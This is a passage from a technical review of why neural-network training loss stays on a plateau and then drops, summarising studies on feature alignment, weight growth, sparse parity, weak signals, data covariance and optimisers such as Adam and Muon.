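If the loss drops because features grow in magnitude, their directions should change little once the loss starts to fall, and the growth in magnitude should account for most of the fall.

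Atanasov and colleagues put the first prediction in an exact form. After some time $\tau$, the neural tangent kernel should satisfy $K(x,x',t) = g(t)\,K_\infty(x,x')$, where $K_\infty$ is fixed and $g(t)$ is a single growing number. For squared error, the vector $\Delta$ of training errors then follows

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = -g(t)\,K_\infty\,\Delta,$$

so the network takes the same path as a lazy network with kernel $K_\infty$, and $g$ changes only the speed.

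For the second prediction, take the network's outputs $f$ on the training examples just before the drop and multiply them by the best possible constant. In a ReLU network without biases, this is equivalent to growing all the weights without turning them. It removes a share

$$\frac{(f\cdot y)^2}{|f|^2\,|y|^2}$$

of the initial squared error, where $y$ is the vector of correct answers. The rest of the fall requires a change of direction.

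In the earlier example with two modes of strengths 1 and 0.5, this share is 81% at $t = 4$, when the loss has barely changed. In the example with unwhitened inputs, growth alone could remove 89% of the loss, even though the weights still have to turn by 31 degrees during the drop. The second prediction can therefore hold for a network even when the first does not.

### Classifiers that align before they grow

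Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, compared alignment at fixed levels of loss. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 64 hidden units at several initialisation scales, using 300 points from two classes, each a class signal plus Gaussian noise. In their theory, the neurons that respond only to the positive class turn towards the mean of the positive training points. Alignment is the cosine between this mean and the combined weights of those neurons.

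The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ for a label $y = \pm1$, starts at about 0.69 when the output is near zero. Alignment was already high at every initialisation scale when the loss reached 0.6, and it stayed similar until the loss reached 0.01. About 86% of the fall in loss therefore happened with little further change in alignment.

Growth alone can produce a drop of this size. If $yf$ were the same for every point, it would be about 0.2 at a loss of 0.6 and 4.6 at a loss of 0.01. The output would have to grow about 23-fold, which takes less than fivefold growth in each of the two layers.

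This is good evidence for claim (c), but the logistic loss makes the claim easier to satisfy. Once a classifier gets every training point right, growth can bring the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. With squared error, growth in a slightly wrong direction soon stops reducing the loss.

The theory behind the experiment is also less firm for the drop than for the plateau. It assumes that any two training points form an acute angle if they share a class and an obtuse angle if they don't. Under this assumption, Yeom and colleagues prove that the angle to the class mean at the end of the selection stage shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the initialisation scale. For the growth stage, they prove only a lower bound on alignment, and they need further approximations to conclude that alignment hardly changes. It also can't stay fixed forever, because earlier proofs show that such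 classifiers eventually turn towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin.

If directions hardly change during the drop, the network also keeps any error it made when it selected them. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment. The mean of a finite sample differs from the true signal by an angle $\varphi$, with

$$\tan^2\varphi \approx \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\kappa^2}$$

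for $n$ points of one class in $d$ dimensions, a signal of length $\kappa$ and noise of size $\sigma$ in each dimension. With 100 points in 400 dimensions and a signal twice the size of the noise, the angle is 45 degrees. With 400 points, it is 27 degrees.

A very small initialisation keeps the classifier close to this inaccurate sample mean. A larger one lets it learn more of the true direction, but also more of the directions that fit noise. The best scale is in between, and it goes to zero when there is enough data for the sample mean to match the signal.

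Yeom and colleagues found the same trade-off in image networks trained to over 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one network's best test accuracy rose from 53.57% to 59.76% when they divided its output by 16, which strengthens feature learning. Dividing by more than the best value made the results worse. The experiments show that stronger feature learning is not always better, but not that over-alignment causes this decline in deep networks.

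### Growth during the plateau in sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of $n$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network must learn which $k$ bits matter. With 50 bits and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible sets, and the product of any wrong set is uncorrelated with the label, even if two of its three bits are correct.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task and usually saw a long plateau followed by a sharp drop. Two of their results suggest that training isn't searching at random for the right set during the plateau. Random search would succeed most often at the very start, but they saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and very little on the order of the examples.

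The gradient contains a weak but steady signal. If a ReLU neuron's weights all start at 1 and it is trained to increase the average product of its output and the label, the average gradient for weight $i$ is the correlation between the label times $x_i$ and a step function. The step function equals 1 when the bits add up to at least zero. If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying the label by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise, it gives a product of $k+1$ bits.

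These correlations are called Fourier coefficients, and for the step function they are larger for products of fewer bits. With 51 bits, two of them relevant, the gradient is about 0.056 for the relevant weights and 49 times smaller for the others. For larger $k$, the difference between the two gradients shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples.

Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. Over $t$ steps, noise from random batches moves a weight in proportion to $\sqrt t$, but a steady gradient moves it in proportion to $t$, so the relevant weights eventually stand out. The measure rose throughout the plateau, but the loss started to fall only when the relevant weights had become larger than all the others.

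Growth therefore begins before the drop. The weights in the two-weight network also grow exponentially from the beginning, so this timing alone does not contradict claim (c). The harder problem is that growth in a few weights also changes the direction of the neuron's weight vector. If a neuron has 50 equal weights and the three on the relevant bits grow fourfold, the angle between its weight vector and the direction of those bits falls from 76 to 45 degrees.

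Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network exactly, and their solution shows how far the weights still have to turn when the loss begins to drop. The network splits the input into $k$ blocks with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. All the weights start at 1. On average, the gradient changes only the relevant weights, which follow $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$. For $k = 3$, this gives $w = 1/(1-t)$.

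Suppose each block has 10,001 bits. The irrelevant bits then add noise of size 100 to each sum, which is far larger than a relevant weight of 1. The error rate falls from 50% to 49% only when $w$ reaches about 35, at $t \approx 0.97$, and the network is almost perfect by $t = 1$. At 49% error, each block's weight vector is still 71 degrees from its final direction, so most of the turning happens during the drop, which contradicts the order of events in (c).

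Scaling up all the weights by the same factor would not lower the error rate either, because it leaves the sign of the output unchanged. The relevant weights have to grow relative to the others. In this calculation, however, only the error rate plateaus. The loss used in the proof, the average of $-yf$, equals $-w^3$ and falls from the start.

### Later layers can hold back the drop

The loss can also stay flat while features improve, because the layers that use them don't change. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* tests this with polar updates, which set every nonzero singular value of a layer's gradient matrix to 1 before each step. Unlike an ordinary step, a polar step usually keeps its length when the gradient shrinks. With large steps, the loss eventually alternates between two values, so a plateau here means the average of two successive losses stays flat.

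The main experiments used networks with eight hidden layers, shortcuts between them and fixed output weights. The target depended on four of 64 input dimensions. The experiments used the alignment score from *Awakening of the Buddha*, which could reach 1 only if the network found all four dimensions.

The first layer always trained with large polar steps. When the later layers were frozen or took steps at least 200 times smaller than the first layer's, the average loss stayed within 5% in 138 of 144 runs between steps 200 and 1,000, while alignment typically rose by about 0.5. When the later layers' steps were only 3.3 to 53 times smaller, the loss fell by 8% to 14%, and alignment still rose.

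Freezing or unfreezing the later layers partway through a run gives more direct evidence. When these layers kept training, the loss fell by 9.7% between steps 700 and 1,500. When they were frozen at step 500, it fell by only 3.0%. Alignment rose by 0.12 in both cases. When the layers started frozen and began training at step 500, the loss fell by 10.8% and alignment rose by 0.18. The features improved equally in the first two cases, but the loss fell much less in the second, so their improvement alone cannot explain the drop.

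The position of the trainable layer also mattered. Training only the first two layers lowered the loss by 21%, while training the first layer and the last hidden layer left the loss flat in 45 of 48 runs. After the first two layers were trained, resetting the later layers to their initial weights preserved 90% of the final alignment. The aligned features were therefore mostly in the first layer, and the second layer determined whether they lowered the loss.

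Freezing the later layers can limit the drop in loss, but whether it does depends on the optimiser and the architecture. After a short period of ordinary training, training only the first layer with gradient descent or Adam lowered the loss by 21% to 30%. In networks without shortcuts, the loss fell by 27% to 41% with the later layers frozen.

Weight magnitude can also be a poor guide to which features a network uses. In networks with one hidden layer, the most influential input directions matched the target's with an average squared cosine of 0.85 to 0.96, but only 29% to 50% of the squared weight lay along the target's directions. The remaining weight can have little effect on the output if different neurons' contributions cancel.

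### Three possible causes of a drop

A drop can happen because features grow past a visible threshold, because a late component completes a circuit, or because the readout catches up with the features. Each cause predicts a different set of results when an experimenter intervenes near the end of a plateau:

| Cause of the drop | Multiply the learned weights by the best constant | Refit the last layer | Freeze all directions and keep training |
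|---|---|---|---|
| Growth past a threshold | Loss falls at once | Loss falls at once | Drop still happens |
| A late component | Little change | Little change | No drop |
| A readout that catches up | Little change | Loss falls at once | No drop |

Silent alignment on whitened data best fits the explanation that the loss drops when features grow past a threshold. A theorem in the polar-update study gives another example, for an idealised, infinitely wide ReLU network with small, fixed output weights. The network finds the exact relevant input directions while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value. The theorem guarantees that the loss later falls by at least 3% of the labels' variance. The time to this fall is inversely proportional to the size of the output weights, but the time needed to find the directions does not depend on that size.

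Growth in magnitude is not enough to lower the loss if the features point in the wrong direction. In the transformer studied in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, the hidden vectors just after the attention layer grew rapidly early in training, but they were also becoming nearly parallel, and the loss stayed high.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a circuit whose parts depend on one another. They gave a two-layer transformer two images, each followed by a label, and then a query image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. Its loss stalled at $\log 2$, where it gave the two labels about equal probability, and then dropped as the circuit formed.

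The circuit has three parts. The first attaches information about each image to the label after it, the second uses this information to find the label that belongs to the query, and the third copies that label to the output. To test which missing part causes the delay, Singh and colleagues supplied some parts from the start of training by fixing the network's activations to the values those parts should produce, a method called clamping.

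When Singh and colleagues clamped everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. When they clamped only copying, a short plateau remained because the other two parts still had to form together. Clamping both copying and the first part made the curve close to exponential again. They compare this to learning a product of three vectors, where the plateau disappears once two of the vectors have their final values. For the same reason, a network with two weights has a plateau but a network with one weight does not.

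The part that causes the delay depends on the data. More image classes slowed only the matching part, and more labels slowed only the copying part. Both changes delayed the drop. Deleting parts after training would have been less informative, because several attention heads did similar work and removing even the most important one lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

The transformer in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* also fits this explanation, because supplying the correct attention pattern removed its plateau. Strengthening attention to the correct positions helped even when the intervention began 25, 50 or 75 steps into training. The hidden vectors immediately became less alike, and the network went on to solve the task.

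The loss could also drop because the output weights learn to use features that are already good enough. If so, fitting new output weights should lower the loss immediately. An unrestricted refit can also lower the loss when the features are merely small, by making the weights large, so an experimenter should limit the size of the new weights, as in the refits of *Awakening of the Buddha*.

In a deep network, refitting only the last layer may not reveal that the readout lags behind the features. In the polar-update experiments, the first layer's alignment rose from about 0.2 to 0.71 with four layers and to 0.60 with 24 layers while the later layers were frozen. Over that period, the loss on new examples after refitting the output weights on the last hidden layer improved by only 6% and 4%, respectively. When the later layers trained slowly, it improved by 23% and 26%. The layers in between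 were part of the readout that had to catch up, so the test should retrain everything after the aligned features.

In the networks with one hidden layer, refitting the output weights reduced the loss much more, to between a fifth and an eleventh of the training loss. But that test first removed the parts of the hidden weights outside the most influential directions, so it changed the features as well as the output weights. It shows that those directions were useful, but not that the output weights alone kept the loss high.

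More than one cause can contribute to the same drop. In the product of three vectors, the last vector to form is a late component, but it also has to grow, and it grows faster as the other two get larger. Freezing directions while letting magnitudes change would separate these effects most clearly, but this was not done during a drop in any of these experiments.

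## What decides whether a plateau appears and how long it lasts?

The same network can spend a whole training run on a plateau or have no plateau at all. This depends on how large its weights are relative to what the task requires, how balanced its layers are, and on the target, the inputs and the optimiser. Researchers have varied each of these separately, and small weights do not cause some of the resulting plateaus.

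### Turning up the richness

The broadest test is *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, in which Atanasov and colleagues varied the richness parameter $\gamma$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ and tuned the learning rate at each value. They trained MLPs, convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers. The datasets were a million generated digits, a version of CIFAR-10 enlarged to five million images, and TinyImageNet with random rotations and crops. They also subtracted the untrained network's output from that of the network being trained, so that the result started at exactly zero for every $\gamma$.

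A chain of $L$ equal weights shows what $\gamma$ does. Each weight $w$ starts at 1, the output is $(w^L - 1)/\gamma$, and the target is 1, so $w$ must reach $(1+\gamma)^{1/L}$. With four layers and $\gamma = 0.01$, this is 1.0025, so the weights hardly move and the network is lazy. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the weights must grow tenfold. A large $\gamma$ therefore acts like a small initialisation, because a weight that grows from 1 to 10 starts as small, relative to its final size, as one that grows from 0.1 to 1.

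The value of $\gamma$ also changes which learning rates work. Near a solution, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the curvature of the loss. In the chain, this curvature is about $L^2/\gamma^2$ when $\gamma$ is small (the lazy regime) and $L^2\gamma^{-2/L}$ when it is large (the very rich regime). The highest stable learning rate therefore grows as $\gamma^2$ in the lazy regime but only as $\gamma^{2/L}$ in the very rich regime.

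The plateau sets a lower limit on the rate. While the output is still far from the target, each step changes the weight by about

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{\eta L}{\gamma}\,w^{L-1}.$$

With three or more layers, the network needs on the order of $\gamma/\eta$ steps to leave the plateau. With two layers, it needs a further factor of $\log\gamma$. At the highest stable rate, the number of steps is proportional to $\gamma^{1-2/L}$, or to $\log\gamma$ for two layers:

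| Layers | Highest stable rate at large $\gamma$ | Steps on the plateau at that rate | Effect of raising $\gamma$ from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $\gamma$ | $\log\gamma$ | 2 times longer |
| 3 | $\gamma^{2/3}$ | $\gamma^{1/3}$ | 4.6 times longer |
| 4 | $\gamma^{1/2}$ | $\gamma^{1/2}$ | 10 times longer |
| 5 | $\gamma^{2/5}$ | $\gamma^{3/5}$ | 16 times longer |

These lengths agree with the escape times Rawal and DeWeese derived for small layers. The relative starting size of the weights is $\varepsilon = \gamma^{-1/L}$, so $\gamma^{1-2/L}$ equals $\varepsilon^{-(L-2)}$, which is their result for $L$ small layers.

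In real feed-forward networks, the usable learning rates followed the same laws, even when Atanasov and colleagues raised the rate gradually at the start and lowered it later, as practitioners often do. As predicted, deeper networks could learn over a narrower range of $\gamma$. After 1,000 steps on the digits, two-layer networks could learn at arbitrarily large $\gamma$, three-layer networks only up to a certain $\gamma$, and four-layer networks over a still narrower range.

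At small $\gamma$, the loss fell without a plateau, or jumped up first if the learning rate was slightly too high. At large $\gamma$, it stayed flat for a long time, then dropped, often in several steps. A vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet went through two more plateaus after the first. When Atanasov and colleagues plotted the loss against $\eta t/\gamma$ instead of the number of steps $t$, the early parts of the curves for different large $\gamma$ coincided, and the first drop came at the same point. The chain predicts this, because $\gamma$ enters its early equation only through the ratio $\eta/\gamma$.

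### Alignment before the drop depends on the measure

The richness experiments also extend silent alignment beyond the whitened images used in the earlier tests. Atanasov and colleagues computed a kernel from the last hidden layer's activations on held-out images and compared it with the correct labels. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose before the loss dropped in MLPs, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the convolutional network, the rise was small, and alignment fell again after the loss dropped.

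The result depends on how one measures the kernel's overall size. The alignment defined earlier divides by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared strengths along all directions. With that norm, alignment sometimes dipped before the loss dropped. It rose most reliably when Atanasov and colleagues divided by the nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths.

The same change in the kernel can produce both results. Suppose a kernel has strength 1 in each of 100 directions, and the labels lie along one of them. If training raises that strength to 2 but also raises an irrelevant one to 20, the Frobenius version of alignment falls from 0.100 to 0.089, because it squares the strengths and so gives the large irrelevant direction more weight. The nuclear version rises from 0.010 to 0.017. The features have changed during the plateau on either measure, but whether they have moved towards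 the task depends partly on the norm. The evidence for claim (b) is therefore weaker here than in the two-layer experiments on whitened data.

During the drop that ended silent alignment, the largest curvature of the loss always grew to about $2/\eta$, the limit of stability for learning rate $\eta$. A fixed learning rate therefore has to be small enough for the end of the drop, where the loss is most sharply curved, even though most of the training steps may occur on the plateau before the drop.

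### Does a longer plateau lead to a better network?

With enough training, networks with large $\gamma$ matched or beat those with $\gamma = 1$ on test images. Beyond a certain $\gamma$, the gains were small, and networks with different large values of $\gamma$ had similar loss curves late in training and learned similar functions. If training stopped too soon, accuracy peaked at an intermediate $\gamma$, because the networks with the largest $\gamma$ were still on their plateau or had just left it.

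In earlier studies that repeated their training data, by contrast, strong feature learning often made test results worse. The image networks of Yeom and colleagues fit that pattern, getting worse beyond a certain richness. With fresh data, a network cannot lose accuracy by memorising a fixed training set, so the main drawback of a large $\gamma$ is slower training. Atanasov and colleagues note that this makes the richest networks unattractive in practice. A long plateau therefore does not mean that training has failed, or that the network will learn better features than a moderately rich one.

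### Which layer starts larger

Both $\gamma$ and a common initialisation scale treat all layers alike. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) showed in *Get rich quick* that changing the balance between layers can create or remove a plateau without changing the initial output.

They began with a linear network with one hidden neuron, $f(x) = a\,w\cdot x$, where $a$ is a number and $w$ a vector. As in the two-weight network, each layer learns faster when the other is larger. If both layers have the same learning rate, gradient flow keeps the difference

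$$\delta = a^2 - |w|^2$$

constant. The start is balanced if $\delta = 0$. It is upstream if $\delta$ is positive, which makes the earlier layer learn faster, and downstream if $\delta$ is negative, which makes the later layer learn faster.

With whitened inputs and a target $\beta\cdot x$, the three starts lead to different loss curves:

- From a small balanced start, $w$ first turns towards $\beta$ and then both layers grow, as in silent alignment.
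- From a strongly upstream start, the product $aw$ approaches $\beta$ exponentially, so there is no plateau. The kernel barely changes, and the network is lazy.
- From a strongly downstream start, $a$ quickly finds the best output that the initial direction of $w$ allows. The network then has to turn $w$, which takes a time proportional to $|\delta|$.

The downstream case has a plateau even though the first layer is large. Let $\varphi$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\beta$, and let $\beta$ have length 1. After the quick adjustment of $a$, the remaining loss is a share $1 - \varphi^2$ of the loss at zero output, and $\varphi$ obeys

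$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \frac{1}{|\delta|}\,\varphi\,(1-\varphi^2).$$

If $\varphi$ starts at 0.1, the first adjustment removes only 1% of the loss. Removing half of the loss takes another 23 units of time with $\delta = -10$, and 230 with $\delta = -100$. The square of $\varphi$ follows the same sigmoid as the product in the two-weight network, but here the sigmoid describes a change in the direction of $w$. The loss drops because of this change, so claim (a) holds but claim (c) does not.

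Nonlinear networks are different because turning a ReLU neuron changes which examples activate it. An upstream start can therefore produce rich features even though the weights move very little. Let $\mu$ be the magnitude of the product $aw$ for one neuron. In a strongly upstream network, $\mu$ changes at a rate proportional to $\delta$, and the direction turns at a rate proportional to $\delta/\mu$. A neuron that starts with a thousandth of the magnitude turns a thousand times faster but grows at the same absolute rate, so the alignment stage can be very short, with no long wait for growth. This agrees with Rawal and DeWeese's result that a single small layer causes no delay that depends on its size.

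Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a wide ReLU network to reproduce the outputs of a narrow one. With two inputs, the wide network's neurons aligned closely with the narrow network's from an upstream start but not from a downstream one. With 100 inputs, small upstream starts gave the lowest test loss. A downstream ReLU network can often fit the data by rescaling its neurons without changing their directions, and it enters a slow alignment stage only if it has too few neurons to do so.

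Researchers made the first layer of larger networks learn faster by dividing its initial weights by a constant. In networks without normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's weights by that constant to keep the initial output the same. The change made the first-layer filters of image networks more like edge detectors and reduced the number of examples needed to learn an artificial hierarchical task. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, shrinking the initial embeddings, which made up less than 6% of the weights, shortened the delay before grokking. These experiments measured features and generalisation, so they are more direct evidence for faster feature learning than for a shorter plateau in the training loss.

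### When the first signal is weak

A network can have a long plateau even when the length of its weight vector is fixed. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies a single neuron that learns a direction $v$ in $N$ dimensions. Each input $x$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and its label is $f(v\cdot x)$ plus noise. The neuron computes $f(w\cdot x)$ with the same $f$. Training uses each example once and rescales the weight vector $w$ to length 1 after every step.

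The average loss depends only on the correlation $m = w\cdot v$. In high dimension, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $v$, with $m$ of about $1/\sqrt N$. For $N = 3{,}000$, $m$ is about 0.018, which is an angle of about 89 degrees.

To see how strongly the loss responds to $m$, write $f$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $t$, $t^2-1$ and $t^3-3t$. They are uncorrelated with one another when $t$ is Gaussian. If $c_j$ is the normalised coefficient of the polynomial of degree $j$, the average loss is

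$$2\sum_{j\ge1} c_j^2\,(1 - m^j)$$

plus a constant for the noise. The information exponent $k$ is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, with a coefficient that is not zero. When $m$ is small, the term with $m^k$ dominates, so the average gradient towards $v$ is proportional to $m^{k-1}$.

For a linear target, this gradient does not shrink as $m$ goes to zero, so a random neuron can detect $v$ at once. For a quadratic target, it is proportional to $m$, and for the cubic $t^3 - 3t$ it is proportional to $m^2$, which is about 1/3,000 at the start when $N = 3{,}000$. Targets of the same degree can have different exponents. The cubic $t^3$ has exponent 1 because it contains a multiple of $t$, and subtracting $3t$ removes this linear part and raises the exponent to 3.

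| Target $f(t)$ | Information exponent | Examples needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors | Share of the learnable loss removed at $m = 0.018$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1 | $N$ | 1.8% |
| $t^3$ | 1 | $N$ | 1.1% |
| $t^2$ | 2 | $N\log N$ | 0.03% |
| $t^3-3t$ | 3 | $N^2$ | 0.0006% |

For $N = 3{,}000$, the expressions in the third column equal 3,000, about 24,000 and 9 million. For any exponent $k$ of 3 or more, the number is $N^{k-1}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

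Two effects produce this power. Let the step size be $\delta/N$ and the number of examples be $\alpha N$, where $\delta$ no longer means the balance between layers. Without noise, $m$ would grow by about $\frac{\delta}{N}m^{k-1}$ per step. Starting from $N^{-1/2}$, it would need about $\frac{N}{\delta}N^{(k-2)/2}$ steps to reach a fixed size when $k$ is at least 3. But each example also pushes the neuron in a random direction. Over $\alpha N$ steps, these pushes change $m$ by about $\delta\sqrt{\alpha/N}$, which must not exceed the starting correlation of $1/\sqrt N$, so $\delta$ can be at most about $1/\sqrt\alpha$. With $\delta$ at this limit, setting the number of steps needed equal to $\alpha N$ gives $\alpha = N^{k-2}$, or $N^{k-1}$ examples in total.

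Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, which lasts until the correlation is clearly positive, and a descent phase, which covers the rest. The descent phase needs a number of examples proportional to $N$, whatever the exponent. For exponents of 2 or more, the search phase therefore takes up almost the whole run when $N$ is large.

In simulations with $N = 3{,}000$, runs from random starts used 300,000 examples for the quadratic target and 90 million for $t^3-3t$. When the neuron started at $m = 0.5$, it learned either target within 1.5 million examples. Runs from random starts also took very different paths during the search, while runs started at $m = 0.5$ closely followed the average dynamics. Plateau length can therefore vary a lot between seeds even when the drop looks the same.

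This plateau comes from a weak signal rather than small weights, since the weight vector has length 1 throughout. The neuron's direction starts to change before the loss falls much. For $t^3-3t$, the neuron turns from 89 to 73 degrees as $m$ rises from 0.018 to 0.3, but this removes less than 3% of the learnable loss. Most of the turning happens during the drop, unlike in silent alignment. Small initial weights and a weak signal can occur together, and making the weights larger then removes only one of the causes.

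In the model, the neuron starts with the right function $f$, which a real network would have to build. With the wrong function, the plateau may never end. If the label is $t^2-1$ and the neuron is linear, the average gradient is zero everywhere and the neuron wanders indefinitely. If the neuron and the target have matching quadratic terms but quartic terms of opposite sign, the neuron can leave the search phase but then get stuck, in one example at a correlation of about 0.71.

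The sparse parity networks of Barak and colleagues had to detect a similarly weak signal. Kumar's theorem covers the cubic $t^3-3t$ but not the sampling noise that makes the search so slow here.

### Uneven variance in the data

The calculation above assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, asked whether real data could explain why plateaus seldom appear in practice despite being common in theory. They extended Saad and Solla's equations to inputs with any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and found that the data affect the dynamics only through the distribution of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, which are the variances of the inputs along their main directions.

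In solutions of the equations for a student and a teacher with two hidden units each, reducing the variance equally in all directions made the plateau longer and lowered its loss. The plateau's length grew faster than the inverse of the variance, whereas in a linear network, halving the variance would only double all training times. When the average variance was held at 1 and the directions were split into a high-variance half and a low-variance half, a larger difference between the halves shortened the plateau.

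Yoshida and Okada compared the theory with two real datasets, using a student network with two hidden units. Training produced clear plateaus on IRIS, a small set of flower measurements with an average variance of 15.9, but not on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with an average variance of 0.112. They point out that MNIST may still have a plateau that is too long and too low to notice. The lack of a visible plateau is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

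Covariance matrices of real data have many different eigenvalues, which often follow a power law. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, Worschech and Rosenow (2025) gave the inputs 1, 4, 16 or 64 distinct variances, with the same total each time. In the run they show, the $l$-th variance is proportional to $1/l^2$, so the largest is 16 times the smallest when there are four variances and 4,096 times when there are 64. The plateau got shorter as the number of distinct variances increased, and eventually disappeared. But the final approach to the solution slowed from exponential decay towards a power law, because the network learns low-variance directions slowly.

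Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, found the same trade-off in phase retrieval, where one neuron learns the quadratic target $(w_\star\cdot x)^2$. They let the $i$-th variance fall as $i^{-a}$, with $a > 1$, and drew the target's weights at random. A larger $a$ made the correlation with the target grow faster at first. The escape time was still proportional to $\log d$ for $d$ inputs, because a random start has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt d$. After escape, convergence was slower than with equal variances.

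In this problem, when the plateau ends depends on the error measure. The loss depends on two quantities that weight each direction by its variance. With $a = 2$ and 10,000 inputs, the ten strongest directions hold about 94% of the variance, so a neuron can greatly lower its loss by learning 0.1% of its weights. The average squared error of the weights hardly changes during this period and starts to fall only after the loss has almost converged, as the neuron learns the many low-variance directions.

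Uneven variance helps in these models because the target depends partly on the high-variance directions, but it can do harm when the target does not depend on them. In *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied phase retrieval on data with variance $1+\lambda$ in one direction perpendicular to the target and variance 1 in every other direction. The network has a quadratic activation function and as many hidden units as inputs.

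When the weights are small, the gradient of the loss makes their components grow at a relative rate of 3 along the target, $1+\lambda$ along the uninformative high-variance direction, and 1 along all others. If $\lambda$ is greater than 2, the component along the high-variance direction grows fastest. With $\lambda = 10$, for example, its rate is 11, compared with 3 along the target. Gradient descent therefore turns away from the target at first and needs smaller steps to stay stable. Both the unevenness of a dataset's variances and whether its strongest directions carry information about the labels therefore matter.

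### Optimisers that equalise the steps

Most of these plateaus depend on small gradients producing small steps, and several popular optimisers make step size less dependent on gradient size. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Without averaging over time, Adam is close to sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount $\eta$.

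If sign descent takes steps proportional to the final weight $\gamma^{1/L}$ in the chain of equal weights, the number of steps needed to leave the initial saddle point no longer depends on $\gamma$ or the number of layers. Atanasov and colleagues conclude from this model that silent alignment does not occur with sign descent or Adam.

The earlier network with two modes shows why. Its target strengths were 1 and 0.5, and gradient descent turned the weight vector towards the stronger mode long before the loss fell. Under sign descent, all four weights grow at the same speed, so the vector stays at 45 degrees until the weaker mode is complete, and there is no selection stage. The loss still falls slowly at first. It is at 98% of its starting value when the weights reach 0.1 and at 50% when they reach 0.5. But starting from smaller weights no longer makes the wait noticeably longer.

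Evidence from real networks is less clear. Using Adam, Atanasov and colleagues mapped which combinations of $\gamma$ and learning rate let a convolutional network learn, but they did not time its plateaus. The Wide-ResNet that Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained with Adam aligned before its kernel grew noticeably, so the conclusion from the chain cannot apply to every network. This may be because a chain of single weights has no alternative directions in which to align.

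Muon, a newer optimiser, equalises the size of updates across directions of a weight matrix instead of across individual weights. It does this by replacing the singular values of the gradient matrix with values close to 1 and keeping the singular vectors. Braun and colleagues studied the useless high-variance direction using an idealised version of Muon, spectral gradient descent, which uses the polar updates described earlier and no momentum.

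In this setting, the network's weights along the target, the high-variance direction and all other directions provably grow equally fast at first. The number of steps this lasts does not depend on the number of inputs $d$, because the weights in every direction contribute to the output. If each grows by $\eta = \kappa/\sqrt{d+\lambda}$ per step, where $\kappa$ is a small constant, $d$ cancels out and the average output after $k$ steps is about $k^2\kappa^2$.

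This reverses the order of the two-stage account, since the weights grow before they align with the target. All directions start equal and grow equally, so the network's alignment with the target stays at its initial value of $1/\sqrt d$ during this first period. The irrelevant directions then stop growing while the target direction continues, which raises the alignment. The spectral method also did better than gradient descent in simulations with power-law spectra and with limited data. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a special starting point with equal weight in every direction.

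Equalising the steps does not prevent every plateau, since the loss also stayed flat in the earlier polar-update experiments when the later layers hardly moved.

### Normalisation, shortcuts and batch size

Most measurements of how architecture affects training concern the range of learning rates that work. In the richness experiments, vision transformers without layer normalisation had a sharp upper limit on the learning rate. A higher rate shortens the plateau in the chain model, so normalisation could help a network escape sooner by allowing a higher rate, but this experiment recorded only final accuracy, not escape times.

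Shortcuts between layers changed the learning-rate law. In convolutional networks with shortcuts, the law at large $\gamma$ varied with depth. When Atanasov and colleagues divided each block's contribution by the square root of the depth, the laws became much more similar across depths. The effect of shortcuts therefore depends on how strongly each block contributes.

Older studies also examined the classic plateau, in which hidden units are slow to specialise. Yoshida and Okada cite a 2017 study by Orhan and Pitkow, which found that shortcuts eliminate the singular regions of the loss surface associated with such plateaus. Yoshida and Okada's own earlier study found that the plateau is less severe with several output units than with one. They add that neither feature determines whether a plateau appears, since the same architecture can produce very different loss curves on different data.

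Batch size had little direct effect when every example was new. At a fixed learning rate, the average loss followed almost the same path for batch sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, although small batches made the curve noisier. At large $\gamma$, however, the highest usable learning rate for MLPs was lower with batches of 16 than with batches of 256. A small batch could therefore lengthen the plateau indirectly, by limiting the learning rate.

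## Is there one universal mechanism?

Researchers who call two-stage training universal may be making any of three claims:

- Universal curve: every network has a plateau and then a drop.
- Universal cause: every network with such a curve has it for the same reason.
- Universal law: different networks follow the same equations once time and size are put on a suitable scale.

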